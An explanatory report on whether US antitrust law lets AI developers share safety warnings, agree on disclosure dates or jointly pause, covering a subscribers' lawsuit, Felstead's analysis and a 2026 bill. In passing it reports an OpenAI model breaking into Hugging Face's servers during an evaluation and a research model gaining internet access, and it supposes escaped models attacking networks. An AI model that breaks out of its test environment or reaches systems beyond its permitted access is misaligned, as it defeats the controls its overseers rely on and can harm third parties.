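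Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has seen it. Developers that have seen the framework can interpret a submission date better than customers can. Customers would like to interpret the date too, because a review can delay products they plan to build on a new model. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) warns businesses about this risk.

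If the government tested models earlier, it would be harder to infer a launch date from a submission date. A model that officials test halfway through training might be months from release, or might never be released. Just Security suggests that developers could reasonably want earlier tests after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation.

### Why can developers share a date for publishing a flaw?

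People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair before they publish the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. If several companies' products have the same flaw, the companies need a common publication date. Otherwise, the first to publish would show attackers how to break into the others' products.

The date set for publishing a jailbreak reveals little about anyone's future products. The date depends on how long the repair takes, and customers learn the details at the same time as everyone else. If developers A, B and C agree to keep a jailbreak secret until 12 May, none of them learns when the others will release a model or what they will charge.

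When developers agree on a date to publish a flaw, they should avoid tying its repair to a product. If developer A says it will fix the flaw in its next model on 5 May, the others learn a launch date. Developer A can instead say that it will be ready for the flaw to be published on 12 May.

The date should also apply only to publishing the details, so that each developer can protect its customers as soon as it has a fix. With ordinary software, releasing a fix early can endanger others, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed. This is less of a problem for AI models that run on the developer's own servers, because attackers may notice that a jailbreak has stopped working but can't inspect the fix.

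The June order also told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with volunteers from industry. It is meant to confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the distribution of repairs. The clearinghouse could collect each developer's estimate of how long it needs and announce only the final date, so developers would not have to tell one another what else their engineers were working on.

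### OpenAI's September pause

A developer that stops work for safety reasons can announce this publicly, tell a competitor privately, or agree with competitors that they will all stop. The delay to its next model might be the same in each case, but the legal risk is very different.

OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Fortune reported on 26 September that this was the company's second pause. In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause and new safety procedures.

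The September pause could have delayed models in training by up to 11 days, or longer if restarting took time. Because OpenAI also stopped evaluations, safety tests might have been delayed even for a model that had finished training. Both competitors and customers could work this out from the announcement. A bank about to sign an annual contract with another developer could use it to decide whether to wait for OpenAI's next model.

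Public announcements also let competitors challenge one another's safety claims. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued after the August pause that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Customers and outside experts could then compare the two companies' explanations.

If OpenAI had phoned a competitor on 20 September to say that it had stopped training, the competitor could have had several days to sign customers to long contracts before they heard about the pause. For its own safety, the competitor needed to know how the model had reached the internet, so that it could check its systems for the same weakness. OpenAI could have explained that without mentioning the pause.

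Pauses are harder to conceal now that OpenAI has published its rules for stopping work. Its monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they must pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A competitor that learns staff spent two days investigating an alert can therefore infer that work stopped, even if nobody says so. To prevent that inference, OpenAI could leave out how long the investigation took.

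### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, two days before OpenAI's pause began, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition.

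The plaintiffs argue that the companies made most of this agreement in public on 12 September. That day, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

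Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged deal as a public agreement to "pace the frontier". Axios reports that the companies had already used similar words in a joint letter.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The July statement was largely a request to governments, so it is weaker evidence. The plaintiffs therefore rely heavily on the replies to Amodei's essay, and will have to show that those replies committed the companies to something. Felstead notes that courts have refused to find an agreement merely because firms were aware of one another and reacted to one another.

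Some of the statements could support either side. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The plaintiffs could argue that he knew a joint slowdown would be illegal without one. Anthropic could reply that a company asking for permission to talk has not yet agreed on anything. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He might have meant joint action, or only that OpenAI would show on its own that its models were safe.

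OpenAI's pause does not help the plaintiffs much, although it began eight days after the exchange of statements. The company had its own reason to stop, because one of its models had just reached the internet. A court would more easily infer an agreement if several developers had postponed launches by similar periods without such a reason. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims.

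### Could developers lawfully agree to pause?

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks an agreed pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the one most likely to violate antitrust law. A developer that pauses alone mostly lets others overtake it. In 2023, an open letter asked all developers to stop training their most advanced models for six months. None did, and Felstead suggests this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

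Felstead's analysis starts from a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, in which all developers pause if one developer's model fails a dangerous-capability test. They could resume work once adequate safeguards are in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What developers promise | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they may face public pressure | Low, because they make no agreement |
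| Pausing agreement | To have their models tested, report failures to one another and pause | High, because a court might apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises an auditor to pause if its own or another developer's model fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one developer's failure still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | Nothing, because the law makes them pause | None from obeying the law |

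The pausing agreement is risky because it limits output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se. Even if a pause only delays a model, as developers could argue, the delay is a loss for customers, because competitors may overtake the model before it comes out six months late.

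Using an auditor would not hide the timing either. If the auditor tells four developers that one of their models has failed, the other three know that at least one launch will be late. When the auditor lets work resume, they also know roughly when competition will restart.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also make it easier to prove an agreement. Developers will stop only if they trust their competitors to stop, so they want clear promises, checks and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff could use all of these as evidence.

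Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that lower prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

The main counter-argument is that frontier AI is different in kind, because an accident could be catastrophic and would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause that depends on test results and has outside monitoring. *NCAA* offers some support. The Court applied the rule of reason there because college football cannot exist unless teams agree on some rules. Courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule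 to an unfamiliar arrangement.

This argument suits a narrow pause better than a general slowdown. The engineers banned competitive bidding on every project, dangerous or not, whereas a pause could apply only to models that had failed a particular test. But unlike a football league, AI models can exist without an agreement between their makers. The developers would also have to argue that competition drives them to release dangerous products, which is close to the argument the Court rejected in the engineers' case. A company's lawyers could expect years of litigation and a risk of triple damages even if the argument eventually succeeded.

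OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead explains that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. At that point, the two companies might be agreeing to limit output.

Agreeing on a longer government review would raise a similar problem. A developer acting alone can offer officials 60 days instead of 30, but it may lose a month of sales to competitors that don't. If the leading developers all agreed to offer 60 days, they would remove that disadvantage by delaying all their launches. According to Just Security, antitrust fears would probably prevent such an agreement, although a proposed exemption would protect some coordinated delays. The existing review gives developers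 little antitrust protection because the executive order calls it voluntary, so a developer that waits longer is not obeying a legal requirement.

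## Does a safety purpose make sensitive information lawful to exchange?

Developers that warn each other about a danger take less legal risk than developers that agree to pause, because a warning is not an agreement to limit output. But a warning can still contain competitively sensitive information, such as a launch date, which a competitor can use to time a price cut even if the sender's purpose was safety.

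A safety purpose can help to justify exchanging sensitive information if the recipients need it for safety work and use it only for that. Suppose a developer's unreleased model escapes from a test and breaks into a competitor's servers. The competitor's security team needs to know at once what the model can do, how it got in and when the attack began. These details reveal something about an unreleased product, but the team might not be able to find and repair the damage with vaguer ones. The team does not need the model's price or launch date, so the emergency would not justify sharing those.

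EU law similarly allows firms to defend a restriction of competition under Article 101 if, among other things, it is indispensable to a benefit that consumers share. American courts are less receptive to safety arguments, largely because of the Supreme Court's decision in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States.

### The engineers who would not compete on price

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members in the 1970s, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories and other structures. Its code of ethics barred members from giving clients any price information that would let them compare engineers on price. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss the fee. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued the society in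 1972, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in 1978.

The society argued that its ban protected the public. It said that designing a structure well takes a lot of testing and calculation, and that an engineer who had won a job with a very low bid would be tempted to do less of it. Clients who always took the lowest bid would therefore end up with dangerous structures.

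The trial court never examined whether the society's argument was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, so defendants cannot justify one with just any reasonable argument. The society's argument weakened its position, because the ban could protect the public only if it kept fees higher than bidding would have.

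The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, so such an exception would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. An industry that believes competition is dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers did. Under the ruling, clients may still choose an engineer by reputation, and engineers acting on their own may decline to quote a price before understanding the job.

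The Court's reasoning did not depend on how great the danger was, so AI developers would not answer it by arguing that their products may become more dangerous than any bridge. Even a Just Security article defending wider collaboration on AI security accepts that public safety arguments do poorly under the rule of reason.

The decision is weaker authority against an exchange that suppresses no competition. The engineers had agreed to keep price comparisons from every client, so the harm was obvious. A developer that sends its competitors a jailbreak and a way to block it takes nothing away from customers. Unless the plaintiff can show harm to competition, the developers do not need to justify the exchange on safety grounds.

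In a footnote that supports this reading, the Court noted that lower courts had upheld some marketing restraints related to product safety, as long as they did not harm competition and were reasonably connected to protecting the public. Its example was a 1970 case in which a maker of hair products stopped a wholesaler from selling its professional products to the general public. The two companies were supplier and customer, so the case offers only limited reassurance to competitors.

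Developers can also argue that sharing safeguards gives customers a better product. The Court named safety, alongside quality and durability, as something competition improves. If developers share a way to stop criminals from tricking AI agents, businesses that use those agents benefit directly, and a court can count that benefit without asking whether competition is good. The argument is weaker for safeguards against biological weapons, because those safeguards mostly protect people who are not the developers' customers.

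Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have left open whether courts could ever consider benefits other than increased competition, at least in the professions. Blackmun still voted against the engineers because their ban went much further than safety required. It applied even when a client had given several engineers complete information about a project. A developer would face the same objection if it included a launch date in a warning that works just as well without the date.

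### Two statutes that already protect some exchanges

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), first enacted in 1984, gives some protection to competitors that do research together. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Participants that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. A customer that lost $10 million could then recover $10 million instead of $30 million.

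The NCRPA covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. As quoted by Felstead, it excludes exchanges between competitors about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution if the information is "not reasonably required" for the venture. For example, two developers building a classifier together could probably discuss what each design would cost to run, since they have to choose between designs. They would have no such reason to discuss the cost of running the models the classifier will protect.

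Felstead thinks joint work on methods for attacking models in tests, or on benchmarks for how well models resist attack, would probably qualify. But the protection applies only to people who are making or carrying out a contract, so it would suit a year-long research project better than a phone call about a jailbreak discovered that morning.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is better suited to urgent warnings. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator", a "defensive measure" or related assistance for cybersecurity purposes. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw or a method of bypassing a security control. The Act does not protect exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or future competitive plans.

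Malicious code that an attacker hid in a developer's training data would probably fit the definition. A jailbreak might fit too, if a court regarded a model's safeguards as a security control. But a finding that a model can help a novice culture a virus would not fit, because it endangers people, not a computer system.

In early December 2026, the 2015 Act was in force only under a stopgap measure. It had already lapsed twice and was due to expire again on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act's protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include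 a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A developer that relies on the Act therefore needs a plan for another lapse.

### What may members of the Frontier Model Forum do with a warning?

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement restricts how members use information, in addition to limiting the subjects they may share. As a private agreement, it cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law, but it can help members show that an exchange really serves safety. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

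- detecting threats and improving security;
- developing models more safely;
- preparing for incidents;
- evaluating models;
- improving safeguards;
- safety research;
- writing internal safety policies;
- monitoring for unusual behaviour or misuse;
- finding and repairing flaws in the recipient's own systems.

The second of these uses lets members fix known safety gaps by creating artificial training data from what they learn. It is the hardest to separate from ordinary product development. If a warning shows that models ignore instructions during long tasks, a recipient may train its model to follow them, which will also make the model more useful to customers.

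Restrictions on use also have a weakness, because people cannot forget what they have learned. Suppose the head of a safety team hears that a competitor will launch in October, and her own company then asks how long her team needs to test its next model. She may try to ignore the competitor's date and still give a shorter estimate than she otherwise would have. The restriction would work better if the sender left out the date or if the safety head had no part in launch decisions.

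### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It follows the model of the 2015 Act but covers dangers from AI itself. According to the text from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, companies could exchange information or assistance about six kinds of risk:

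- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens US national security;
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure or makes its operators lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health;
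- AI substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down;
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes;
- someone could gain unauthorised access to AI, either creating a substantial risk of one of these outcomes or benefiting one of the four countries.

The list covers most of what the Forum's members say they share, but leaves out many ordinary harms. For example, the bill would not protect developers that warned each other about a chatbot encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves.

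Companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with one of these risks. The bill's definition of "exclusive" would let an insubstantial part of what they do serve another purpose. If sued, the companies would have to prove it was more likely than not that they met this test.

A company that receives information would be protected only if it used the information for security and had "reasonable internal controls" against other uses. A large developer could store warnings where only safety staff can open them, and keep those staff out of pricing meetings. A start-up where the same five people handle both safety and pricing would find this difficult.

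The bill would not protect exchanges of price or cost information, or exchanges used to fix prices, divide or monopolise markets, or organise a boycott. Separate provisions would protect some agreements to delay or limit AI, if the companies first notified the Justice Department. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the conduct would probably make AI more dangerous overall.

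The bill had not become law by early December 2026, as far as public reports show. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. If Congress does not pass the proposal before its current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

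### One warning under four sets of rules

Suppose a safety team drafts this message to its competitors:

> Our next coding model, due out on 20 October, broke into a simulated water company's network in three of ten attempts. Please use the attached test on your own models. Each attempt cost us $90.

| Part of the message | NCRPA | 2015 Act | Forum's permitted uses | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
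| The test | Covered if the developers have a joint research contract | Doubtful, unless it describes a real flaw or method of attack | Recipients may use it to evaluate their models | Probably protected |
| Three successes in ten attempts | Covered if the joint research needs the result | Doubtful, because it describes an ability and no particular attack | Recipients may use it to judge the danger | Probably protected |
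| The next coding model is due on 20 October | Probably marketing information, so excluded unless the venture needs it | Not protected, because it concerns future competitive planning | Recipients may not use it to plan a launch | Not expressly excluded, but the sender would have to prove its purpose |
| Each attempt cost $90 | Excluded unless the venture needs it | Not protected | Recipients could use it only for safety work, such as planning a test | Not protected |

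The 2015 Act's list of unprotected exchanges includes customer lists and future competitive planning, but the new bill's list stops at price and cost information. Everything else falls under the bill's exclusive-purpose test, which concerns why a company shared something, not what the information reveals. If an engineer carelessly mentions the 20 October launch date, a court might protect the whole message because the engineer had no commercial motive, even though the competitor would still learn the date. Congress could close this gap by copying the longer list from the 2015 Act, though it might then have to allow for emergencies in which recipients need to know about an unreleased model.

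On cost, though, the bill is stricter than the NCRPA, which lets research partners exchange cost figures that their project reasonably requires. The bill has no such exception, even if recipients want to know whether they can afford to run the test. The sender can instead tell them how many attempts the test takes, so they can calculate their own costs.

Information that falls outside these protections is not automatically illegal to share. The rule of reason would apply, and a single mention of a $90 testing cost would probably do little harm to competition. But the developers would lose the certainty that the statutes are meant to provide. The sender could delete the date, the product and the cost and still share nearly everything another safety team needs.

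### Does legal uncertainty stop useful warnings?

Felstead wants to change the law because companies that exchange safety information risk legal costs and bad publicity while the public gets the benefit, so they may avoid even lawful exchanges. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may need a lawyer's permission to phone a competitor, and the lawyer takes no personal risk by refusing.

According to Just Security, delay can do as much damage as refusal. A lawyer has to study the facts of each exchange, while attackers may start using a flaw within hours. Asking the government first is too slow, because Justice Department business reviews and FTC advisory opinions often take months. Smaller companies suffer most, since they have fewer lawyers and most do not belong to the Forum. The clearest public example is the dispute over distillation, in which Forum members avoided discussing countermeasures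 because of antitrust concerns.

There is little independent evidence of how many useful warnings companies have withheld. The Just Security article relies partly on what employees of leading developers have said in off-the-record meetings, and its writers helped develop the proposal behind the bill. Companies also have other reasons to keep quiet, including trade secrets and rivalry, and can use antitrust law as a respectable excuse. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

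The bill might not reassure cautious lawyers either. An earlier draft by the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead supported, would have protected companies that shared information "for the purpose of" preventing, investigating or reducing a frontier model risk. The 2026 version requires an exclusive purpose and makes companies prove it. A lawyer who now worries about the rule of reason would instead worry about which commercial purposes a court will consider "insubstantial". Even so, a lawyer could approve a warning about a biological weapon faster with a list of covered risks than with only the general words of the Sherman Act. Companies could prepare for the remaining questions by setting up internal controls and a standard form for warnings.

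### Would guidance be better than an exemption?

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November preferred agency guidance to an exemption. Their best argument is that officials can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a statute. Nobody knows which AI dangers will matter most in three years, and a law written around today's six risks could soon protect the wrong exchanges. One expert also feared that if safety could excuse harm to competition, companies would ask courts to excuse it for many other social goals. That expert thought *Professional Engineers* might already bar courts from weighing such goals against harm to competition.

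The experts were asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such agreements limit output directly, so the answers do not show that they would oppose an exemption for sharing jailbreaks or test methods.

The antitrust agencies' guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the agencies can withdraw it. Restoring their old collaboration guidelines unchanged would not help the largest developers much. Felstead notes that one of the old safe harbours applied only to firms with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another only where at least three independent research efforts could compete with the joint one. A business review letter could address a specific proposal, but the Justice Department may decline to state its intentions, which would leave the companies more worried than before.

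The cybersecurity precedent suggests that agency guidance and legislation can work together. The agencies published their statement on sharing cyber threat data in April 2014, and 20 months later Congress passed the 2015 Act. Just Security argues that the Act made the law far clearer, though it may not have changed much of what was lawful. For AI, the agencies could start by explaining how they view technical warnings that contain no commercial details. Congress could then protect those exchanges from private lawsuits without deciding whether developers should also be allowed to slow down together.

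### Are the companies asking for the right reasons?

Some officials distrust the AI companies that want an antitrust exemption. On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked the week before for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development. In October, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

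The suspicion has a sound economic basis. A large developer can afford the lawyers, auditors and tests that new rules require, while a start-up may not be able to. If large developers were also allowed to coordinate, they could face less competition from both newcomers and each other. They might sincerely believe that this would make AI safer and still profit from it, so outsiders could not learn much by judging their sincerity.

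But the officials were mainly reacting to proposals for a joint slowdown. Law360 describes the October request as seeking a broad exemption that would allow one. A developer that shares a method for detecting poisoned training data does not create a barrier to competitors, especially if start-ups can get the method too. The bill's protection for information exchange would be open to companies of any size. The officials' objection applies more to the bill's provisions on coordinated delays, which Congress could remove without affecting the rest.

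Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but also propose a structure for safety talks between the companies. Doubts about the companies' motives are a good reason to insist on such a structure. If an outsider keeps a record of what the companies tell each other, and a lawyer removes launch dates and costs before anything is sent, the exchange can be useful even if nobody trusts them.
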